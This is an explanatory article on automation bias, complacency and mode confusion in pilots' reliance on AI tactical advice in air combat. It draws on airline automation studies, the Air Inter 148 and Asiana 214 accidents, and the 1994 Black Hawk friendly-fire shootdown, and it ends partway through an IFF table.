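# Automation Bias and Trust Calibration Toward AI Tactical Recommendations in Air Combat

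## The pilot's decision and the advice an AI gives

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the aid's reliability in the current situation. Researchers developed both ideas by studying people who supervise machines, many of them airline pilots. They now also apply to fighter aircraft, because companies and air forces are testing AI systems that identify contacts, rank them by danger and recommend when to fire or which way to turn. A pilot may shoot down a friendly aircraft by following wrong advice, or be hit by a missile after ignoring a correct and timely warning.

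No public study measures how pilots use AI tactical advice in combat. The evidence comes from airline cockpits, friendly-fire inquiries, simulators, test flights and experiments on military personnel. These settings differ from a fighter cockpit mainly in how much time people have and how much they can check.

### One engagement beyond visual range

In combat beyond visual range, the pilot knows the target only through sensors and other people's reports. The US Navy training text *Flight Procedures* describes fighters steering by their own radar and directions from ground controllers long before anyone could see the other aircraft. Air forces publish little about the timing of these engagements. FlyAndWire (2020), a hobby site for users of an F-14 flight simulator, gives a usable sequence, though its numbers are only illustrative.

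Two fighters patrol while a controller describes the "picture", the layout of the aircraft ahead. When the fighters "commit", they leave the patrol route and fly toward the contacts. A second article from FlyAndWire (2020) puts this at 50 nautical miles or more. If both sides fly head-on at 500 knots, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every 3.6 seconds, and the aircraft meet three minutes after a commit at 50 miles. The pilots must shoot before then. The US Navy's *Intercept Procedures Textbook* places the first stage of an intercept, which is for missiles with their own radar, beyond 20 nautical miles. The fighters reach that distance 108 seconds after committing. FlyAndWire's latest point for committing is 15 miles before the expected firing range, so a pilot who waits that long has 54 seconds before reaching that range.

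Detection usually comes before the commit and is the least hurried step. A radar return gives the contact's position, height and speed, but not its nationality. Tracking software joins successive returns into one moving symbol, and in newer aircraft it merges reports from several sensors into a single displayed contact, called a fused track. The pilot must then confirm that the radar contact is the one the controller is talking about. In FlyAndWire's account, the pilot gives a position and asks the controller to "declare". The engagement continues if the pilot's and controller's positions for the contact agree within 3 nautical miles and 3 degrees and the controller answers "hostile". At the speeds assumed here, the aircraft get almost 3 miles closer during a ten-second radio exchange, so a slow answer can use up nearly all of the distance tolerance.

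For identification the pilot may have five kinds of evidence, and they are of unequal value:

- IFF (identification friend or foe) is a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, and NATO doctrine makes Mode 5, the current encrypted version, the standard for entering a theater of operations. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friend's transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, and a civilian aircraft has no military reply to give.
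- The radar signature can reveal the aircraft type, for instance through reflections from the turning blades of its engines. This works only from some angles, and it does not help when both sides fly the same type.
- The contact's own radar emissions can be compared with a stored library of known signals.
- A datalink shows what other aircraft and ground stations have tracked.
- A controller, on the ground or aboard an AWACS radar aircraft, can declare the contact friendly or hostile. The datalink track and the controller's call may both rest on the same distant radar, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

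The signal library has a known weakness against radar modes that nobody has recorded. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) recounts an example from the F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern border in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led the fighter wing involved, described a Russian SA-20 air defense system that intelligence had already located. The jet did not identify it, possibly because the system was transmitting in an unrecorded wartime mode. The SA-20's radar was on the ground, but an airborne radar in an unrecorded mode would pose the same problem.

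Rules of engagement set out what a pilot must establish before firing, and even a certain identification may not be enough. Under the standing rules of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. For other shots, the orders for each operation set how much proof is required, so the same evidence may be enough in one campaign but not in another. The pilot must apply this test by judgment alone, in the same minute or two available for the identification.

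Then the pilots divide the targets among themselves and fire. Their missiles may take tens of seconds to arrive, and the other side may have fired as well. Each pilot must choose between keeping the radar on the target, which helps guide the missile, and turning away to survive.

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) acknowledges that modern communications allow someone outside the cockpit to make these decisions, but holds that this is "seldom, if ever, appropriate" in this kind of fighting and leaves execution to the lowest level that can carry it out. An AI's advice therefore reaches the person with the least time to examine it.

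### Four kinds of advice

An AI can advise at any of these steps, and the pilot's means of checking it shrink as the engagement goes on.

An identification ("this contact is hostile") is the easiest kind of advice to check, because the pilot can compare it with the IFF reply, the controller's assessment and the contact's emissions. But if the AI used the IFF reply and the datalink track to make the identification, their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

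Lockheed Martin (2026) was the first manufacturer to describe a flight test of such advice in any detail. It announced in February 2026 that an AI model aboard an F-35 had produced an independent combat identification on the pilot's display, which it called a first. The model sorted out signals that could have come from more than one kind of emitter. Engineers then labeled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw both the older system's answer and the model's, displayed in the same style. This is useful because the pilot knows to look further when the answers differ. But both answers probably relied on the same antennas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Lockheed Martin gave no accuracy figure and did not report what the pilot did when the answers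 differed.

A pilot can only partly check a threat ranking ("deal with the left-hand group first"). The pilot can see which contact is nearest and which is pointing at the formation, but no cockpit instrument measures the other pilot's intent, and the pilot usually has to infer what missiles the other aircraft is carrying. Someone or something has also already identified the contacts on the list as threats, which the pilot may not notice.

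An engagement recommendation ("fire now") combines the judgments that the target is hostile, that the missile can reach it, and that waiting would be worse. The pilot can check the first against the identification evidence and the second against the fire-control computer, which fighters already carry and which displays the missile's reach. The third is a forecast, and the pilot can compare it only with his or her own experience. In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, gave this kind of advice in a Swedish Gripen E fighter. According to Saab (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer, Centaur flew the maneuvers itself and cued the pilot to fire. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* adds that on the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D with a pilot aboard, and that the targeting data came from the Gripen E's own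 sensors.

Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish F-18 pilot, had considered almost exactly this arrangement three years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence* (Ichaso, 2022). Ichaso found it hard to imagine a pilot riding as a passenger while the AI flew into a firing position and then handed over the weapons. Ichaso thought it more likely that pilots would keep flying while the AI diagnosed the threat, gave warnings and suggested defensive maneuvers. Pilots who fly the approach themselves can check a firing cue more easily, because they have followed the geometry from the start and don't have to reconstruct it.

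Advice on a maneuver ("turn now") is the hardest to verify in time. Pilots can reject a turn because of fuel, terrain or a wingman's position, but they cannot calculate in their heads where an enemy missile will run out of energy. BAE Systems has tried an aid of this kind, Rattlesnaq, in a Typhoon simulator. Defence Industry Europe reports in *BAE Systems tests Avioniq’s Rattlesnaq AI system* that the software models the missiles and draws a threat boundary that moves with the situation. It also shows the pilot the most efficient maneuvers and the firing options, according to Army Recognition's *Eurofighter Typhoon fighters test integrated AI to guide pilots through hostile airspace*. A drawn boundary is better than a bare command because the pilot can see the reason for the turn. However, the boundary is only as good as the missile model, and the pilot has no second source in the cockpit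 to check that model against.

### Where cockpit advice stands in late 2026

The best-known trial took place in August 2025, when US pilots in F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s worked with an AI "air battle manager" called Starsage, made by the company Raft. An air battle manager is the controller who watches the radar picture and directs fighters by radio. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* is the source of most public detail, and Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relies on it. Starsage compared the pilots' check-in calls with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne. Later, when pilots asked for a threat assessment, it reported a single "heavy" group of five enemy aircraft. ("Heavy" means three or more, and FlyAndWire (2021) gives the usual limits of a group as 5 nautical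 miles and 5,000 feet.)

The word "directions" overstates what the AI was reported to do. Its two reported outputs were a roll call and a description of the enemy, and neither told a pilot to shoot or turn. The sensor feed was simulated, a human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask for a human instead. Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that the system cuts decision time from minutes to seconds and gives every pilot their own controller. Fox News reported no error rate for the system or for human controllers. The trial shows that pilots can hold such a conversation with an AI in flight, but not whether they noticed, or would have noticed, a wrong answer.

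AI has also reached cockpits in wartime, though to supply information about threats rather than recommendations. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that AI tools had been passing threat intelligence to aircrews since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that the tools took two to three seconds to convert top-secret material into a form that crews were allowed to see, a task that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the command had data showing that many aircraft had been saved, but he did not present it. The information reached crews without a person handling each item, so a mistake in the conversion could reach them just as fast.

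In Sweden, Saab has since built its own agents. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, from November 2026, describes them flying a Gripen E through beyond-visual-range scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab intends the same family of agents either to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an uncrewed aircraft. In the United States, the research agency DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 with a human supervising. These trials show that the software can carry out tactics in a real aircraft, but they provide little evidence about advice, because an agent that controls the aircraft does not need a pilot to agree to each turn.

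France and Germany scrapped the joint fighter of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in June 2026. France now wants a national aircraft flying by 2040, but its air force chief still hopes to develop the "combat cloud", a network for sharing data between aircraft, with Germany and others, according to Ruitenberg's *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that an Airbus-led consortium is pursuing a separate German-backed fighter. The rival Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan is further along, and its prime contractor has won a £4.6 billion development contract, according to Aviation Week's *Edgewing Secures $6B Contract To Advance GCAP Development*. Shephard Media reports that BAE Systems has proposed a "virtual co-pilot" for Tempest, the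 British project that grew into GCAP. It would take over some of the pilot's tasks and might appear as an avatar in the cockpit. The co-pilot is still a concept, and none of these aircraft will produce evidence about pilots' reliance on AI for years.

The pressure to rely on AI will come sooner, from uncrewed wingmen, the combat drones that a fighter pilot directs. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the US Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 drones by 2032. Officials and companies have suggested three to eight per crewed fighter. If eight drones each needed one decision during the 54 seconds of the earlier example, the pilot would have less than seven seconds for each. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that the service risks "drowning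 people in the data" once it has connected everything. Cropsey wants the software to reduce a complex battle to a decision that feels largely intuitive to the pilot. This is a reasonable answer to overload, but if the display is simplified by hiding evidence, the pilot loses the information needed to catch a mistake.

### Four outcomes, and the threshold behind them

Advice may be right or wrong, and the pilot may accept or reject it. This gives four outcomes.

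| | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The aid helps: the pilot fires at an aircraft that is in fact hostile | Disuse: the pilot dismisses a correct warning and loses the time it offered |
| Advice is wrong | The aid harms: the pilot fires at a friend. This is a commission error if other evidence contradicted the advice | The pilot catches the error: an IFF reply contradicts the advice and the pilot holds fire |

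During the engagement, the pilot knows only the column of the table, which is whether he or she followed the advice. The row, which is whether the advice was right, becomes clear afterwards, if at all. A pilot who checks everything and a pilot who checks nothing look identical as long as the advice is right, so researchers can tell them apart only by including wrong advice in the experiment. A pilot in the lower left cell, who followed wrong advice, made no error of reliance if nothing in the cockpit contradicted it, however bad the result. The table also covers cases where the aid gives no warning. If the aid reports no threat and the pilot stops looking, missing an enemy is an omission error.

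How often an identification aid's advice is wrong, and in which direction, depends partly on its decision threshold. The aid typically computes a score for how likely a contact is to be hostile, and calls the contact hostile when the score passes this chosen value. A hit is a hostile aircraft that the aid calls hostile, a miss is a hostile aircraft that it fails to call hostile, and a false alarm is a friendly or neutral aircraft that it calls hostile.

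In an invented case with 100 hostile and 100 harmless contacts, an aid with a low alarm threshold might detect 95 of the hostile contacts, miss 5 and raise 20 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it might detect 80, miss 20 and raise 4 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Designers need better sensors or a better model to reduce both. When hostile aircraft are rare, most alarms can be false even from a good aid.

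The right probability threshold for firing depends on how bad each error is. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, firing makes sense only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds nine in ten, or 9/(9 + 1). If the contact has just launched a missile, wrongly holding fire is far worse, so the required probability falls. The rules on self-defense make roughly this allowance.

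The pilot also has a threshold, even if it is unwritten, and applies it after the aid has applied its own. A designer who fears misses may set the aid's threshold low and rely on the pilot to reject the false alarms. That works only if the pilot has evidence the aid has not already used and enough time to examine it.

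## Automation bias, complacency and mode confusion in airline cockpits

A pilot can follow bad advice even with independent evidence and the time to examine it. The best record of this comes from airliners, because their crews have supervised capable automation since the 1980s and their flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the instruments showed. Researchers and investigators have described three separate failures, any of which could also happen to a fighter pilot using an identification aid.

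Automation bias concerns what the pilot does with an output. For example, the aid labels a contact hostile, and the pilot fires even though a valid friendly IFF reply appears beside the label. Complacency concerns how often the pilot checks the system. A pilot who hardly looks at the raw radar picture because the aid has missed nothing for weeks is complacent if the aid fails often enough to justify more looking, even on a day when nothing goes wrong. Mode confusion concerns what the pilot believes the system is doing. A pilot who thinks the aid is using live sensors when it is still in a training mode will mistake simulated contacts for real ones, even if the pilot checks carefully and trusts the aid no more than it deserves.

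Automation bias, complacency and mode confusion can lead to the same accident, but they need different remedies. Showing contrary evidence next to the automation's advice may help a biased pilot, who gives that advice too much weight. It doesn't help a complacent pilot who isn't looking. A pilot who is mistaken about which mode the automation is in needs a clearer mode indicator.

### The false engine fire

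In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, which have computer screens in place of most dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without reporting it, which could lead to omission errors, and sometimes gave false information, which could lead to commission errors.

In the best-known event in this research, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indications of an engine fire.

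Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This makes pilots' own accounts of how they used a new cockpit aid, a common source of evidence, less reliable. A pilot who reports having checked the advice may be sincere but mistaken, so recordings of where the pilot looked are better evidence.

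The experimenters also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, so careful pilots may simply both feel responsible and check more. The result is still a reason to doubt that a rule naming the pilot as the responsible decision-maker will by itself make pilots check the automation.

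The pilots' experience might explain the engine shutdowns, since real fire warnings should usually be obeyed. Students don't have that experience, and experiments on them also allow a comparison with people who have no aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes one such experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when a marker passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report 6, and gave a wrong instruction on 6.

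Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student obeyed none of them.

These students thought the aid was fallible, guessing on average that it reported 81% of events when it actually reported 94%. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more. Believing an aid is imperfect is therefore not enough to make people check it.

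The aid nevertheless improved the overall result, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. But a machine that always followed the aid's instructions would have scored 88, so the students added less than one point. If they had handled the 12 faulty events as well as the students without the aid did, they would have scored about 95. Overreliance lowered their score by about six points, slightly more than the five they gained from having the aid.

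Skitka next tested whether a second person helps, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The "co-pilot" in each pair also had to watch the instruments, while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they had to verify. Students who had both kinds of error explained to them beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omission errors.

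A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it had no single pilots for comparison. Having two people watch the same aid is apparently a weaker safeguard than one might expect, perhaps because each expects the other to catch the mistake.

### Why people stop checking

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of complacency. Participants supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer of the system's failures than the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

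The second result suggests that people can monitor an automated system but pay less attention to it when they have other tasks. They shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it, and a system that behaves consistently does not seem to need it. Changes in reliability probably reminded them to check.

Missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person who checks as often as the failure rate warrants will still miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. To prove complacency, an experimenter has to know how often the person should have checked, given their other work. Parasuraman and colleagues compared two groups with each other rather than with that standard. Their result shows that people whose automation had constant reliability could have detected more failures under a similar workload, but not that doing so would have been the best use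 of their attention.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both appear in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. In Skitka's work with the students, though, explaining the errors cut one kind by about a third.

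Automation bias has more to do with attention than its name suggests. People can follow wrong advice because they never look at the contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. Only the third is an error of judgment. Telling a pilot to trust the aid less will not help if the pilot looks at a friendly IFF reply without registering it.

Newer evidence comes from drivers, who are far more numerous than pilots and have less training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviews the record of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role, and judged that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software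 update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether the update worked, which fits the failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt.

The paper also cites a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. A pilot who moves between aircraft with different aids, or between versions of one aid, could do the same.

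### Two approaches flown in the wrong mode

Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of January 20, 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The captain had planned the descent correctly. The chart showed a slope of 5.5%, or 3.3 degrees, which meant descending at about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

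The pilots could give the autopilot a descent command either as an angle or as a vertical speed. A single button switched between the two. Both appeared in the same small window, an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The airline's procedure called for switching to the angle mode before the final turn. The investigating commission thought the captain might have delayed the switch because the controller was still assigning headings, which were easier to follow in vertical-speed mode.

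The recorders allowed the commission to reconstruct the descent almost second by second.

| Seconds after the descent began | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot leaves level flight, 11.2 nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon | Neither pilot mentions the change of mode |
| 17 | The vertical-speed needle is at the end of its scale and has turned amber | The co-pilot reports the landing gear down |
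| 26 | The aircraft drops below the planned path | |
| 30 | Airspeed reaches 192 knots | The captain extends the airbrakes to slow down |
| 40 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its position | Neither pilot calls out the height check |
| 42 | | The captain remarks that they must watch the descent, and the co-pilot interrupts with a report on their alignment with the runway |
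| 57 | An automatic voice announces 200 feet | |
| 58 | Impact | |

The instruments displayed the true rate of descent for about 40 seconds, but both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's sideways position because the turn toward the runway had been too tight. The captain noticed the speed rising and used the airbrakes, but did not find the cause. The commission concluded that the captain cannot have known the rate of descent, since nothing else would explain the lack of a reaction. Seven weeks before the accident, the same captain had overridden the autopilot of another A320 when it was descending at 5,000 feet per minute, which supports this conclusion.

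The commission never established that mode confusion caused the Flight 148 accident, although the accident is a standard example of it. The commission preferred two explanations. The first is mode confusion, in which the captain entered 3.3 after forgetting to change the mode, or after pressing a nearby, identical button that switches the altitude display between feet and meters. The second is a slip, in which the captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode but dialed in 3.3 out of habit because it was the number from the briefing. The commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable. It also concluded that the design of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. A display that made 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet per minute look very different would have guarded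 against both errors.

The evidence for a misunderstood mode is stronger in the crash of Asiana Flight 214. On July 6, 2013, the Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft toward the altitude the crew has selected. The accident summary *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* explains that the crew had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and that the aircraft was already below 2,000 feet. The aircraft therefore began to climb.

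The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed through engine power, into HOLD mode. In HOLD, it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but only momentarily, because it was still slowing. The engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the desired path. Either fact should have led the crew to abandon the landing. They noticed that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, 15 seconds later at that rate of descent, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload,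 fatigue and reliance on automation. It also blamed the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described adequately. The crew misread the mode and failed to watch the speed, and better monitoring could have prevented the crash even if they had never understood HOLD.

In both accidents, pilots changed a mode without saying so. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that the Asiana pilot selected flight level change without calling it out, and the NTSB later recommended that the airline reinforce such calls in training. A call lets the other pilot compare what a colleague intended with what the panel shows.

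The accidents also involved both main approaches to cockpit design. Airbus builds limits into its flight computers that pilots cannot exceed in normal operation, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override the limits by pushing harder. When the automatic system changes engine power, the thrust levers stay put on an Airbus but usually move on a Boeing, so that pilots can see and feel the change. On Flight 148 the engines were idling while the levers stood at the climb setting, whereas on Flight 214 the levers matched the engine power and three pilots still missed the problem. Kahn and colleagues compare the two manufacturers and conclude that each philosophy has its own risks. They recommend that designers apply one philosophy consistently and explain any exception to people who know the older version.

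That recommendation is harder to follow with AI. The identification model that Lockheed Martin tested on the F-35 could be retrained and reloaded between flights, so its behavior could change without any visible change in the cockpit.

### When following the aid is sound policy

Following an aid that is right 98% of the time is sound policy rather than bias when the pilot has no time to check it and nothing else in view contradicts its advice.

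When there is some time, checking pays if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss that catching the error would prevent. On the other side, C is the loss from the time spent checking. In the last term, f is the chance that checking makes the pilot reject good advice, and M is the loss from rejecting it.

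In an invented example, following wrong advice causes a loss of 100 units and rejecting right advice causes a loss of 10. The aid is wrong 2% of the time. Checking its advice reveals 80% of its errors but also leads the pilot to reject 5% of good advice. The check therefore prevents an expected loss of 1.6 units and causes one of about 0.5 through mistaken rejections. Checking is worthwhile if the delay causes a loss of less than about 1.1 units. Early in an engagement, a delay of a few seconds may cause almost no loss. With an enemy missile on the way, it may cause a loss far greater than 1.1 units, so a pilot could be right to check the aid's advice at 50 miles but not at 15.

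Following the false engine fire message, by contrast, was automation bias, however reliable such messages usually are. The pilots could have quickly checked the message against other cockpit indications, and because they didn't, they lost the use of a healthy engine.

The 98% figure is also an average, which can hide errors in the cases that matter. If 2% of contacts are friendly, an aid that labels every contact hostile is right 98% of the time even though it misidentifies every friendly contact.

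A glance at one independent cue can show a pilot which advice needs a longer check. Suppose the aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong, and the cue contradicts 15 of the wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. When the cue agrees with the aid, the advice has about a 0.5% chance of being wrong. When it disagrees, the chance is 15 in 64, or about 23%. The pilot can then accept most of the advice quickly and spend time only on the 64 disagreements. This works only if the cue is independent of the aid. Pilots can't do these sums in combat, so a squadron would have to turn them into simple rules before the flight.

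An aid can also be right about each fact and still give poor advice. In 2010 an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after takeoff and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount how the warning system gave the crew a long series of actions, often repeating them, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew eventually set the list aside, worked out which systems still worked, and landed safely. The warning system could not weigh the failures against one another or judge the situation as a whole. A fighter aid that identifies 98% of contacts correctly may likewise give bad advice about what to do next.

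Experiments with newer AI suggest that people cut back on checking even when no lives are at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. The extra effort was only a small inconvenience, so the result does not show a sensible trade between time and accuracy. It suggests that rejecting advice in a cockpit should take no more button presses than accepting it. The participants were not pilots, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a trained crew.

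### From the airliner to the fighter

The findings about attention probably carry over best to air combat. A fighter pilot always has several tasks at once, and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under that condition. An engagement lasts much less than the 20 minutes in their study, but a pilot can grow used to an aid over a long patrol or months of flying. Flight 148's two pilots failed to read a working instrument in plain view during a 58-second descent, which is close to the 54 seconds that a fighter pilot who commits late has before reaching firing range.

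Most airline emergencies allow more time than air combat does. The Qantas crew had more than 90 minutes, enough to try the automated instructions, find them inadequate and make another plan. The Asiana crew had the standard option of climbing away and trying the landing again. A fighter pilot can sometimes turn away too, but this gives up the shot and may leave a wingman exposed. A missile already fired at a friendly aircraft may be impossible to call back.

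A pilot flying alone may not be much more likely to accept a wrong identification than a crew of two, since Skitka's students did no better in pairs. Flying alone matters more for mode errors, because the airlines' main procedural defense is for pilots to announce each mode change to a colleague. A single-seat pilot has no colleague in the cockpit, so the display has to make the mode obvious by itself. AI aids will add modes to keep track of. When Helsing's Centaur flew the Gripen's maneuvers and cued the pilot to fire, the pilot had to know at every moment whether Centaur or the pilot was flying. A pilot directing several uncrewed wingmen would need to know the same about each one.

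The largest difference in air combat is that an enemy is trying to cause errors. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right, so their commission errors were clear mistakes. A fighter pilot often has to choose between two doubtful sources, and the error rates from these experiments cannot predict that choice. Gauge faults in an airliner are not deliberately timed, but an opponent can jam a radar, imitate a friendly signal or transmit in a mode that nobody has recorded, and will try to do so when a mistake would do the most harm. The same deception may mislead both the aid and the instruments that the pilot would use to check it. An aid that was right 98% of the time in peacetime exercises may do much worse on the first day of a war, when the pilot will still have the habits formed in those exercises.

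## Expectation-driven misidentification and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

Pilots can misidentify an aircraft even without enemy deception or bad advice from a machine. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*, no friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft has killed more people since the end of the Cold War. Most of what misled the F-15 pilots came from people and procedures. For example, a flight schedule omitted the helicopters' times, and a radar crew did not mention the helicopters.

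Expectation-driven perception means interpreting unclear evidence as what one expected to find. It is often useful, since a pilot who expects a tanker at a certain place will recognize it sooner. It becomes dangerous when the expectation is false and the evidence is too brief or faint to correct it.

An Air Force accident board gathered testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a later review by the investigative agency of the US Congress, corrected the board on several points. Both had to rely heavily on the pilots' memories because the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape. Leveson, Allen and Storey add in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the pilots were under investigation for negligent homicide, which probably influenced what they said.

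### What the F-15 pilots expected to find

A coalition had banned Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. The written rules kept other allied aircraft out of this zone each day until the first fighters had searched it for hostile aircraft. Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots about the exemption.

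The daily tasking order listed the helicopters' flying times only as "as required". According to Leveson and colleagues, an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule because its pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron never flew low missions and had not made that effort. Given the information they had, the two F-15 pilots reasonably expected to meet no friendly aircraft.

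### From radar contact to missile launch

Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* states that the Black Hawks reported entering the zone at 9:21 and landed at Zakhu. At 9:54 they left for Irbil, far inside the zone, and told the crew of the AWACS radar aircraft where they were going. The controller did not know the code name they used for Irbil and did not look it up. He assumed that they would stay near the border as usual. When mountains hid the helicopters from radar, the AWACS crew believed they had landed and removed the "H" symbol that marked them on the screens.

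The F-15s reported entering the zone at 10:20 on a different radio frequency, so the helicopter crews could not hear them. About two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. The AWACS crew replied that they had no radar contact there. The reply meant only that their radar did not show the aircraft at that moment, but a pilot who expected no friendly aircraft in the zone could easily take it to mean that none were there.

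The pilots then tried IFF, which had four modes.

| IFF mode | Purpose | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General identification | Sent 42, the code for outside the zone, instead of 52 | Reported no reply |
| II | Identifies the individual aircraft | Sent the correct code | The lead pilot had planned to use only Modes I and IV |
| III | Unencrypted, military and civilian | Not in use in the zone | Not in use in the zone |
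| IV | Encrypted, for high confidence | One transponder survived. It had been on, but tests could not establish whether it fully worked | The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second, then none |

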